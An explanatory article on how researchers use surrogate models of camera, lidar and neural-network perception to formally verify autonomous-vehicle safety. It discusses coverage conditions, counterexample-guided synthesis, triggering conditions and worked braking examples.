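# Surrogate models of camera and lidar perception in the formal verification of autonomous vehicles

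## Why does verifying a self-driving car need a stand-in for its cameras and lidar?

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Cameras and lidar supply most of its data about the road. A lidar is a scanner that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The vehicle's perception component is the software, usually one or more neural networks, that turns the images and scans into quantities that matter for driving, such as the distance to the car ahead.

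Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated bound. It has worked for ordinary software. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites machine-checked proofs for a C compiler and for the core of an operating system. A comparable proof for a car needs a model of everything that affects the car's motion, including what the cameras, the lidar and the perception component will report in each situation. The real components are too complex to serve as that model, so researchers replace them with a simpler one, called a surrogate, and prove safety for the vehicle with the surrogate built in.

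### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a self-driving car as four components connected in a loop. The state, s, is the set of true quantities that matter for safety, such as position, speed and distance to an obstacle.

- The sensor produces an image or scan: img = h(s, ξ). The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for everything besides the state that affects the picture, such as lighting and weather.
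- The perception component turns the image into an estimate of the state, right or wrong: ŝ = p(img).
- The controller turns the estimate into a command: c = k(ŝ).
- The vehicle dynamics turn the old state and the command into the next state: s′ = f(s, c).

The next image then comes from the new state s′, so engineers call this a closed loop. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a simple example, emergency braking. The state consists of the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v. Twenty times a second, a network estimates the distance from a camera image, and the controller uses that estimate and the true speed to choose a braking command u between 0 and 1. In each 0.05-second step, the distance falls by 0.05·v and the speed falls by 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u). If the network estimates the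 distance as 40 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away, the controller may brake too gently. The car is then closer and faster at the next step than it should be, and the network must make its next estimate from an image taken there.

### Testing, falsification and proof

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and records what happens. It works on full-scale vehicles with all their software, which formal verification so far does not, but it covers only the cases that somebody ran. One simulated road in a paper by Ghalan and colleagues has 133 camera positions, and ten strengths of bad weather at each position already make 10^133 combinations. Statistical inference can extend test results to cases nobody ran, but it can require a great deal of testing. The same paper cites an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, demonstrating an improvement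 on that rate at the 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

Falsification is a directed search for a run that violates the property. One confirmed violation is enough to disprove the property, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it holds. In practice, falsification and proof work together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop verification, describes a tool that first simulates random runs to look for violations and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

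A proof usually relies on the reachable set, which contains all states the vehicle can get into from given starting states. On a plot of distance against speed, the starting states form a patch, and the crashes form a strip where the distance is zero and the speed is not. Every time step moves the patch and changes its shape. If the patch never touches the strip, no run from those starting states ends in a crash, including runs that nobody simulated.

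The true patch soon has an outline too complicated to compute, so the tool draws a simple shape around it, such as a box. This shape is called an over-approximation because it contains every state the system can reach and usually others. Take the braking problem with a distance of 20 to 21 metres and a speed of 10 to 10.5 metres per second, and suppose that the estimates possible there lead to braking commands between 0.6 and 1. One step later the distance lies between 19.475 and 20.5 metres and the speed between about 9.60 and 10.21 metres per second. No car can reach the corner of that box at 19.475 metres and 9.60 metres per second, because it would have to start at 10.5 metres per second to get that close and at 10 to end up that slow. If the box misses the crash strip, so does the true patch, but if the box touches the strip, the result is inconclusive, since the contact may lie in an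 unreachable corner. The extra area also accumulates from step to step, and the braking problem runs for 238 steps.

Tools can already attempt such proofs when a controller receives the state directly. One of the twelve problems in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues is a cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tool must show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. The network receives the actual gap and speeds as inputs, so the problem involves no camera. Leaving out the camera is typical of the field. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying image-based networks, finds few closed-loop studies that handle camera images directly.

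### Why the real camera and network cannot go into the proof

A proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved, and nobody can write one for perception in terms of pixels. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of requiring a car to detect and avoid every pedestrian in any image that contains pedestrians. Formalising this requirement would mean describing the set of all such images, in every weather and from every camera angle. Any grid of colour values is an image, but most are noise, and no known rule picks out the ones that show a person. A rule that did so without error would itself be a perfect perception component and would solve the problem. *CAMUS* therefore writes the specification with question marks in it: "∀x ∈ ?", for all x in an unknown set.

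Much work on network verification avoids the difficulty by proving something narrower, that the label of one correctly labelled image stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The set of images the proof covers is exact, but it has little to do with driving. Ghalan and colleagues object that if such a set is large enough to include the same scene at night, it also includes images that no camera can form.

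Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose stating the requirement in terms of a simulator's settings instead. The simulator places the pedestrians, so their number and positions are known. The property becomes that, for every setting s, the perception component recovers s from the simulated image to within a tolerance ε. This is mathematically well defined, but the verifier must now analyse the simulator as well. Their demonstration used obstacles one pixel wide on a black-and-white grid.

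A realistic simulator is hard to write as a formula because the sensor it simulates is hard to describe with one. Akinwande and colleagues write that the function h in h(s, ξ) has "no closed-form description". The brightness of a pixel depends on the sun, the air, the surface and the lens, and a lidar return depends on what the pulse hits and at what angle. A formula for one of these effects can look right and still be unsuitable for verification. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical model of fog, in which a single parameter controls how fast the scene fades with distance. It matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, and they abandoned the model. Because they compared the formula with a simulator rather than real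 fog, the result probably understates the problem.

The remaining obstacle is the size of the network. Deciding whether a network satisfies a property is NP-complete for the common ReLU type, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two kinds of verification tool. One always reaches an answer but may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The other is faster and never certifies a false property, but it over-approximates the ranges of values passing through the layers and so sometimes returns "unknown". Memory is also a limit, because the standard programs keep the network's weights and the matrices of the bound calculation on a single graphics processor.

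Results from the annual competition for these tools show their current limits. The figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in one input | What may vary | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From a single pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
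| Object detector, YOLOv2 with a much smaller core | not comparable | 8,112 (52×52 pixels in colour) | Small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by 1/255 of its range | One tool proved all 200; the overall winner proved 123 |
| Indoor object classifier under camera motion | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera position, by about 0.00001 m, or a tiny rotation | 99 of 100 decided |
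| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | Every pixel, at five strengths | None of 45 proved; 36 refuted |

The first row shows that a network's size alone no longer puts a proof out of reach. The range of inputs the proof must cover matters as much, and the ranges in these problems are far narrower than driving requires. The camera-motion problems allow a shift of about a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at 10 metres per second covers half a metre between two frames at twenty frames a second. All these problems also concern a single pass through the network, whereas a closed-loop proof repeats the pass at every step. Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 hours of GPU time to settle the braking problem completely, with greyscale images of only 32×32 pixels. Ghalan and colleagues kept their steering networks to between 5,152 and 101,888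 neurons so that a verifier could handle them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the networks that now drive cars from camera to command, describes formal verification of these networks as much less developed than benchmark testing.

Faster verifiers will keep changing these figures, but they cannot remove the need for a surrogate. Even a verifier with no limits would need a set of images to start from, and only a model of the sensor can supply that set.

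### Two places to cut the loop

A surrogate can replace only the sensor. A sensor surrogate is a function g(s, z) that produces an image or scan for a given state s, where z is a short list of numbers representing light, weather and other conditions. The real network p stays in the analysis, so the proof applies to the weights that will run in the vehicle, and the analysis can reveal an unusual reaction to a particular image. If the developers retrain the network, they can keep the surrogate and repeat the proof. However, the surrogate's images must resemble the camera's in every respect that affects the network, and the verifier must analyze the whole network at every step.

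An output surrogate replaces both the sensor and the network. It assigns to each state s a set M(s) of estimates that the perception component might report there, or a probability for each estimate. The proof then involves no images, so network size no longer limits it. It deals only with a handful of quantities such as distance and speed, for which control engineers have decades of methods. But the proof is no longer tied to the network's weights. M describes how the network behaved on some body of data, and a retrained network needs a new M. Mitra and colleagues point out that network verifiers cannot check M, because it relates the estimate to the ground truth (the true state behind the image), which is not an input of the network.

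Researchers use four kinds of surrogate at these two cuts. Geometric surrogates compute the image or scan from the positions of surfaces and the paths of light between them and the sensor. Generative surrogates are neural networks trained to produce a plausible image for a given state. Error-bound surrogates allow every estimate that satisfies a stated relation to the true state, such as being within half a metre of it. If that relation is enough to prove the whole system safe, it is called a perception contract. Probabilistic surrogates give each possible estimate a probability, which researchers obtain by counting the perception component's errors on recorded data.

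The geometric and generative families usually replace the sensor, while the other two usually replace the sensor and the network together. The survey by Mitra and colleagues covers all four, along with methods that search or sample in a simulator and give statistical evidence. Its case studies include aircraft that follow a taxiway, drones that land by camera, model racing cars and simulated lane keeping. A probabilistic surrogate gives a figure for the risk of failure. With the other families, the analysis normally either shows that the modelled system is safe or fails to show it.

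### What the surrogate has to cover

Every such proof depends on coverage, which means that in each state the real output must be among those the surrogate allows. For an output surrogate, p(h(s, ξ)) must belong to M(s) for every state s the vehicle can reach and every condition ξ in which it is meant to drive. For a sensor surrogate, the network's output on the real image must be among its outputs on the images g(s, z). The images need not match pixel by pixel, and the fog formula shows that a good visual match is not enough. If coverage holds at every step and the models of the controller and the dynamics are correct, every run of the real vehicle is also a run of the model, so a proof that the model is safe also applies to the vehicle. A probabilistic surrogate needs a corresponding condition on its probabilities.

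A surrogate that allows more outputs covers the real system more easily, but it may also allow errors the real system never makes. The resulting loss of provable safety is called conservatism. In the braking problem, an M that permits any distance estimate covers the real network. But it also permits an estimate of a clear road at every step, so no proof can rely on the car braking.

Researchers cannot use the methods they apply to the rest of the loop to prove that a tight surrogate covers the real sensor, because the coverage condition contains the sensor itself, h, and ranges over all the conditions ξ, which nobody can write down. They can sample the coverage condition with recorded or simulated images, but this does not prove it. Akinwande and colleagues therefore state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Mitra and colleagues describe a similar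 limit for surrogates built from data, whose safety assurances hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow operational design domain (the roads, weather, light and speeds its makers intend it for).

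## What must an expert decide before the model is built?

Before anyone collects data or fits a bound, an expert must decide which quantities go into the state s. The output surrogate M(s) has to cover the effects of everything left out, such as the angle of the sun or the paint on the car ahead.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019), published at the 2021 American Control Conference, presents a method for designing controllers that stay safe when perception makes mistakes. An algorithm builds an output surrogate from failures it finds in a simulator, but an expert must first supply several inputs.

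### What the expert supplies

One of the paper's two examples is a car that keeps to its lane using a camera. For this example the expert supplies:

- the state variables of the surrogate, which are the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the lane, and its speed;
- a map, α, from the simulator's state to the surrogate's state (the simulator stores the car's position on a global map, the time of day and much else, and α works out the three variables and drops the rest);
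- the dynamics, which give the possible next states for each state and steering command;
- the starting states and the specification, which says what counts as safe;
- a first guess at perception, here simply that every estimate equals the true value.

The expert also chooses the form of the controller, a formula with a few adjustable numbers. The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The surrogate's state contains the information needed to design the controller. Without the heading, for instance, nobody could tell which way to steer.
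2. The map α can compute the surrogate's state efficiently from any simulator state.
3. An expert provides the state variables, α, the starting states and the specification, as well as dynamics that allow every movement the simulator can produce.

The dynamics model must meet a coverage condition like the one for perception. Ghosh and colleagues assume that it meets this condition, which the laws of physics make easier to meet, and use the algorithm to learn only the perception part.

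Assumption 1 covers the information the controller needs, not everything that affects perception errors. A car can steer correctly without information about the sun, but a low sun may still cause errors in its camera's estimate. The paper addresses this in a separate remark, which lets the designer choose a small set of variables that represents the perception component well enough.

### The loop

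The algorithm then repeats the following steps.

1. Synthesise a controller. A search tries different values for the adjustable numbers until the vehicle satisfies the specification in the surrogate.
2. Search for failures. A falsifier runs this controller in the full simulator, with the real perception component, and uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. A run that violates the specification is a counterexample. If the falsifier finds none within a fixed number of attempts, the algorithm stops and reports success.
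3. Cluster the data. Each moment of a failing run pairs a true state with an estimate, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts these pairs into groups.
4. Fit error bounds. For each cluster, the algorithm draws the smallest box that contains the cluster's states. Over that box it fits a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound, so that every recorded error lies between them.
5. Return to step 1 with the new surrogate.

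The algorithm reports failure if it can't find a controller that is safe in the surrogate, or if new counterexamples leave the surrogate unchanged.

The surrogate has this form for each output i of the perception component:

y_i ∈ {h*_i(x)} ⊕ E_i(x)

Here x is the surrogate's state, h*_i(x) is the expert's first guess at the output, and E_i(x) is the set of errors allowed in that state. The symbol ⊕ means adding each error in the set to the guess separately. If the guess is 20 metres and the errors range from −3 to +1 metres, the estimate may be anything from 17 to 21 metres. E_i(x) contains the errors of every cluster that covers x, or only zero if none does.

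### Keeping to the lane

In the lane-keeping experiment, the car starts up to 0.4 metres from the centre of a straight lane, with its heading off by up to 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), at 15 to 25 km/h. It must stay within 1 metre of the centre, and within four seconds it must come to within 0.3 metres of the centre and 0.1 radians of the lane's direction. The heading θ comes from a compass and a map and is accurate. The distance from the centre, d̂, comes from software that detects the lane boundaries in a camera image. The steering command is p₁θ + p₂d̂, and the algorithm must find the gains p₁ and p₂.

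Initially assuming perfect perception, the algorithm produced gains of −0.5 and −0.8. The falsifier found runs in which this controller failed. In data from only 11 of these runs, the error in d̂ was small when the car was near the centre and well aligned, and unpredictably large elsewhere. After a couple of rounds, the algorithm arrived at gains of −3.93 and −0.63, and the falsifier found no more failures.

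The new gains give the camera much less influence relative to the compass. With the old gains, a camera error of half a metre changed the steering as much as a heading error of 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees. With the new gains, the same camera error has the effect of a heading error of less than 5 degrees.

### Braking for cones

In the other experiment, a broken-down car blocks two lanes and traffic cones warn approaching drivers. A neural network detects the cones and draws a box around them, and the size of the box gives an estimate d̂ of their distance. The surrogate's state contains only the true distance and the speed. The autonomous car must stop before the cones without braking so suddenly that the car behind runs into it.

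When the estimated distance d̂ is at most p₁ metres, the controller brakes at v²/(2d̂), the constant deceleration that stops a car with speed v within the distance d̂. When d̂ is larger than p₁, the controller slows the car to p₂ metres per second, whatever the exact value of d̂.

The algorithm began with p₁ = 25 and p₂ = 7.02. The falsifier found runs in which the network estimated that the cones were within 25 metres when they were much farther away. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the cones are 60 metres away, braking at 0.83 metres per second squared would stop it in time. But if the network estimates 20 metres, the controller brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the most this car can do, and the car behind may hit it.

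After one update of the surrogate, the falsifier found only a few failures, all with a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. Another update gave p₁ = 16.5 and p₂ = 7.6, and the falsifier found no more failures. The final surrogate used 40 counterexamples. It also allows the network to miss the cones altogether beyond 35.2 metres.

The surrogate in this experiment has no car following the vehicle, and its specification only requires stopping before the cones. A controller can therefore be safe in the surrogate and still cause a rear-end collision, so assumption 1 doesn't hold here. Only the runs in the full simulator tested for rear-end collisions. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their success partly depended on expertise in designing the control law.

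### When a relevant variable is missing

The colour of the broken-down car affected the network's errors, but the surrogate had no variable for colour. The final surrogate therefore allows the same errors at a given distance for every car, including cars that look nothing like a cone. As a result, the controller is conservative and ignores estimates above 16.5 metres whatever the car's colour. If the state had included colour, engineers could have looked for a longer usable range for cars of other colours, or given the controller a colour measurement to act on.

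The outcome would have been worse if the simulator had offered only white cars. The falsifier would then have found no failures due to colour, the error set would have been too small, and the surrogate would not have covered a road with an orange car. The loop changes the error sets but never the list of variables, so it cannot correct such an omission. Ghosh and colleagues write that a designer should include the colour of another car in the state if perception is sensitive to it. In their own experiment, the state still consisted of distance and speed even after the falsifier had found failures due to colour.

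A missing variable can do more damage in a probabilistic surrogate. Suppose a detector misses the cones in 30% of frames when the car is the same colour as them and in 1% of frames otherwise, and 2% of cars are that colour. The average miss rate is then 1.58%. A surrogate that uses this average and treats frames as independent gives a probability of about 1 in 250,000 for three misses in a row. But a car keeps its colour from one frame to the next. If misses are otherwise independent, the probability of three in a row is 2.7% for a matching car and about 1 in 1,850 over all cars. The surrogate has the correct average miss rate but understates the risk of three misses in a row by a factor of more than 100.

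The contrast between an object and its background may be a better variable to add than colour, since what mattered was the similarity between the car and the cones. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast, which also covers a black car in front of a black wall.

Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) report a similar case in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, from field tests of an automated road sweeper on a campus. When traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs and the pedestrian's clothes were a similar colour to the barrels, the sweeper hesitated to brake. It did worse in the test with the barrels but without the matching clothes, where it treated the pedestrian as a fixed obstacle and tried to drive around them. These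 tests show that the sweeper has trouble with partly hidden pedestrians, but they don't isolate the effect of colour.

Speed is another variable that is easy to leave out. Ghosh and colleagues dropped it from the error model for lane keeping because the software estimates the distance from a single image. But *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives blurred images at high speed as an example of how perception errors depend on the state. The omission may be harmless at 25 km/h, but anyone reusing the surrogate for motorway driving would have to reconsider leaving speed out.

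Distance alone is also a poor guide to how well a detector works. In a rainy night scene in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the detector's confidence rose slowly to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell again. If the accuracy of such a detector follows its confidence, a surrogate whose error always shrinks as the car approaches would misrepresent it.

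### Are the surrogate's simplifications safe?

The most doubtful simplification is assuming zero error outside the clusters, which makes the surrogate treat perception as perfect in every state that no failing run has passed through. Ghosh and colleagues chose this because they only wanted to describe errors that cause trouble for the controller. In a state without counterexamples, the real errors may be large, but the current controller has so far coped with them. The next controller may not, and the falsifier would then have to find the problem in a later round. This can work for designing a controller, but it is the wrong default for a proof, because having no data about a state doesn't show that perception is accurate there. The allowed error can also change abruptly at the edge of a cluster. If the failing runs covered distances from 20 to 30 metres, the surrogate could allow an error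 of several metres at 30 metres and none at 30.1.

The surrogate also treats the errors of different outputs as independent once the state is fixed. Real errors often have a common cause. Fei and colleagues describe how a blurred image can make an object look larger and therefore closer, and how a detector can merge two overlapping cars into one object with the wrong size and position. This does not threaten safety if the surrogate is made of sets. As long as each output stays within its own range, the surrogate allows every combination of errors, including those that occur together. The only drawback is that it also allows combinations that never occur. If the surrogate uses probabilities, however, assuming independence can be dangerous. When two errors each have a probability of 1% and always occur together, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01% instead of 1%. The experiments by Ghosh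 and colleagues could not test this assumption, because each had an error in only one output.

The algorithm also treats a failed search for a counterexample as success, but a search can easily miss one. In the lane-keeping experiment, runs with uniformly random settings showed none of the failures that the directed search found. The falsifier can also vary only the settings that the simulator exposes. The synthesis step uses the same kind of search to test its controllers on the surrogate, so neither step produces a proof. Ghosh and colleagues state this limit in their conclusion.

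Ghosh and colleagues write that they "do not aim to obtain guaranteed over-approximate abstractions". Their surrogate covers every estimate in the counterexamples used to build it. They argue that it becomes more likely to cover the simulator's other behaviour as the data grow, but say that collecting enough data to cover all behaviour is impractical. The surrogate therefore over-approximates a set of recorded failures, and the controller has passed a directed search in a simulator. Descriptions of the method sometimes claim more than this. The survey by Mitra and colleagues, which treats these surrogates as a variant of perception contracts, calls them "over-approximate" and says that they provide formal guarantees.

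### Knowledge of the sensor and its conditions

Designers of other surrogates face the same choice of variables, including those who train image generators with physical quantities as inputs. Sensor physics can supply part of the list. Elster, Linnhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Design Criteria for Logical Scenarios in Simulation-based Safety Validation*, note that manufacturers' specifications usually cover only ideal conditions, so they calculate from physics how far a sensor can see in rain. Their example is a radar, which measures distance with radio waves. Its maximum range r satisfies

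r⁴ = 10^(−2κr) · σ · C

where σ is the reflectivity of the object, κ is the loss of signal per unit of distance in rain or fog, and C collects properties of the radar, such as its power, wavelength and noise. The properties in C are fixed once engineers have chosen the radar and the viewing angle. The reflectivity and the rain change from scene to scene, so a surrogate has to include them among its inputs or allow for their whole range. The formula also shows how much they matter. In clear air, an object with one sixteenth of the reflectivity is visible at only half the distance.

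Such a formula describes the signal that reaches the sensor, but not how a neural network interprets the data. Xing and colleagues consider it impractical to analyse the recognition algorithm theoretically, so they reason from features that these algorithms typically use, such as texture, colour and shape, and then test the vehicle.

An expert must also set the operational design domain, since coverage has to hold for every condition in it. The road sweeper's domain consists of restricted areas by day, in dry weather or light rain, and at night with enough light. Sensor wear matters too, because a surrogate built from recordings made with new sensors may not cover the same sensors some years later. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, used a literature review and interviews to identify how cameras, radars and lidars degrade over time, and then tested the effects using fixed targets.

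### Collecting sensor effects from experts

The car industry has a standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even when no part of the vehicle is faulty, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot see through fog. The standard requires manufacturers to identify the circumstances that set off such hazards, called triggering conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several established methods for doing so, including fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of causes, and Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities.

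*Towards Serious Perception Sensor Simulation for Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (Linnhoff, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2021) proposed that experts from different organisations build a shared collection of causes and effects for sensors. An effect is any deviation of the sensor's data from the information originally present in the scene. The resulting public collection, PerCollECT, has separate trees for lidar, radar, camera and ultrasonic sensors, which link each effect to the conditions that cause it.

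No simulation can include every effect in the tree, so developers have to choose which ones to model. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (2025), from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the company Persival, describes a procedure in which two experts judge how often each effect occurs in the operational design domain and how strongly it influences the driving function that will use the data. Developers can also run a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary each effect and measure how the driving function responds.

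PerCollECT contains no quantities. A designer can learn from it that rain affects a lidar's output, but must use measurements or physics to find out by how much. Developers also can't validate an effect unless it shows up in an output they can access on the real sensor. This is a practical obstacle when a manufacturer keeps the sensor's internal data closed.

To make the results depend less on the experience of individual experts, Xing and colleagues drew up two structured lists. One covered things in the environment, such as pedestrians, litter and rain, and their properties. The other covered the stages of perception. They then went through the combinations, assuming the worst plausible value of each property. For the sweeper, seven kinds of source led to 87 possible triggering conditions. The team tested 20 of them, and 15 caused unexpected behaviour. Eight of these were risky, including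 two near-collisions in which the safety driver intervened. In one of them, water droplets covered the lidar.

That is a high success rate, but the team had picked the 20 conditions as typical examples, and the tests can't show what is missing from the other 67 or from the list as a whole. People still decided which sources and properties to list.

### Checking the experts against data

Recorded data can reveal some of what the experts have missed. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested this on a car with four lidars on its roof. Two experts drew a Bayesian network of reasons the lidar system might miss an object. These reasons included objects partly outside the field of view, objects hidden behind others, and reflections that depend on the weather and the light.

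The researchers estimated the network's probabilities from 80% of the data, then searched the remaining 20% for scenes with more improbable results than chance would explain. The experts examined these scenes for causes they had overlooked. In the analysis of missed objects, they studied 62 scenes and suggested a new cause in 33. If adding a suggested cause to the network reduced the number of unexplained scenes, that counted as evidence for the cause.

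| Change to the network | Unexplained scenes for missed objects | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | down 24.5% | Accepted |
| Add type of road (motorway or urban) | down 4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Remove "partly outside the field of view" | up 0.5% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | up 29.0% | Rejected |

The original network lacked traffic density, which turned out to affect both how often objects were hidden and how often the system missed them. The result for road type is weak because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. Some suggestions, such as cars loaded on a trailer, remained untested because the data had no labels for them.

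Adee and colleagues also warn that traffic density may only be a proxy for an unidentified third variable, and that repeating the procedure does not prove the list is complete. A surrogate that relies on such a proxy may work well on the roads where the team collected its data and fail on roads where the proxy and the unidentified variable are not correlated.

*Collaborative Approach to Sensor Perception Modelling (SENSI)* (Assadi and Kovaceva, 2025) describes a project that aims to automate more of the work by learning an open model of perception errors from data, including the errors people make when labelling the recordings. The model can replace an expert's guess about the size of an error, but it can only relate errors to variables that somebody has recorded.

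Language models can help search for failures. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a language model turns initial driving scenarios into test cases aimed at perception errors. The simulator has no cameras or perception software, so the researchers add errors directly to the car's information about positions, speeds and lane offsets. The language model can find dangerous combinations of these errors, but not what would cause them in a real camera.

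*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records a triggering condition whenever the vehicle violates a safety constraint. The system describes scenes with symbols and coordinates, which suits conditions such as a hidden object or a narrow passage. The search would miss a failure like the one with the cones, which depended on how similarly a network processed two colours, unless somebody had already included colour in the description.

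## How does an error in the model become a false safety claim?

A short argument by induction extends a proof about a surrogate to a claim about a vehicle. The argument requires a condition on perception called coverage. A perception model leads to a false claim when this condition fails.

### The transfer argument

The verifier computes a reachable set Rₜ for each time step t. R₀ is the set of starting states. Rₜ₊₁ contains every state that the dynamics model allows one step after a state s in Rₜ under a command k(ŝ), where ŝ can be any estimate in M(s). The verifier then checks that no Rₜ up to the last step T contains an unsafe state.

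Two conditions connect the sets to the real vehicle:

- Perception: coverage holds in every state s in Rₜ, so the real estimate there always belongs to M(s).
- Dynamics: for every state s in Rₜ and every command, the real next state is among those the dynamics model allows.

If both hold, the real state sₜ lies in Rₜ at every step. The proof is as follows.

1. The vehicle starts in R₀.
2. Suppose that sₜ lies in Rₜ. By the perception condition, the real estimate belongs to M(sₜ), so the verifier has considered the real command. By the dynamics condition, the model allows the real next state after that command. Rₜ₊₁ contains every such state, so sₜ₊₁ lies in Rₜ₊₁.
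3. Step 2 applies again from t + 1, and so on up to T.

Since no Rₜ contains an unsafe state, the vehicle never enters one. The same argument applies to a sensor surrogate, where M(s) is the set of outputs the real network gives on the images g(s, z).

Mitra and colleagues call the perception condition "conformance" and the proof with M in place "correctness". Conformance is required on sets that the surrogate helped to produce. This is not circular, because step 2 needs conformance only in a state that the previous steps have already placed in Rₜ.

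The argument also assumes that the estimate depends only on the current state and conditions. Many vehicles have a tracker, which is software that follows objects from frame to frame. For these vehicles, the assumption holds only if the state includes the tracker's memory.

For a probabilistic surrogate, the induction compares probabilities. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, prove a version for a detector that either reports an obstacle or doesn't. If the surrogate's range of detection probabilities contains the true probability in every state, the lowest safety probability in the model is no higher than the real safety probability. Their model draws each detection independently, with a probability that depends only on the current state. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if something outside the state, such as the obstacle's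 colour, affects detection in many consecutive frames.

### What one uncovered output does

Suppose that in one state, under a low sun, the real perception system's estimate lies outside M(s). If the vehicle reaches that state in that light, step 2 fails. The verifier may not have analyzed the resulting command, so the next state may lie outside Rₜ₊₁. If it does, the proof doesn't cover the rest of the run, because the verifier didn't analyze what happens from states outside its sets. The guarantee still holds for every run in which the vehicle never reaches that state under a low sun.

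An uncovered output doesn't necessarily cause a crash. A controller that brakes fully at any distance below 25 metres gives the same command whether the estimate is 12 metres or 20. Even if the command is wrong, the next state may still lie in Rₜ₊₁, because that set is an over-approximation. Later frames may also correct the error in time.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulation. They replaced its perception component with a model that adds errors to the true positions of objects. When a pedestrian crossed the road, random distance errors with a standard deviation of up to 12% made little difference to safety. Safety did fall when the tracker kept losing the pedestrian, because Apollo could then no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and failed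 to brake.

### A braking example

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres. The controller brakes fully as soon as the estimated distance falls to 25 metres. The surrogate assumes that the estimated distance always equals the true distance d, so M(d) contains only d. In the model the car comes to rest just as it reaches the obstacle, and the proof succeeds.

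Suppose that the real network overestimates distances by 10%. Its estimate falls to 25 metres when the true distance is 25/1.1, or about 22.7 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second (22 km/h), since v² = 20² − 2·8·22.7 ≈ 36. The proof follows correctly from its assumptions, but it doesn't cover this case because the real estimate is not in M(d).

For a relative overestimate e, the impact speed is 20·√(e/(1+e)) metres per second. Because of the square root, the impact speed falls more slowly than the error. An overestimate of 1% still gives an impact at about 2 metres per second, a third of the speed for an overestimate of 10%.

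Missed detections need a different calculation. Suppose the obstacle comes into view at 44 metres and the detector processes ten frames a second. The car travels 2 metres between frames, so it receives ten frames, at 44, 42, 40 and so on down to 26 metres, while it can still stop in time. The next frame, at 24 metres, comes too late. One detection among the ten is enough, because the car then brakes until it stops.

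Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a single factor determines the result in all ten frames, such as whether the network recognises that kind of obstacle, the probability is 0.1. A test that counts frames would score the detector at 90% in either case. The miss rate alone shows only that the probability of ten misses in a row is at most 0.1, since missing all ten frames includes missing the first.

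The cases in between come from a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was a miss. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) uses such a chain because lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. The miss rate is 10% throughout the table.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Probability of missing all ten frames |
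|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 5,120 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 26 |
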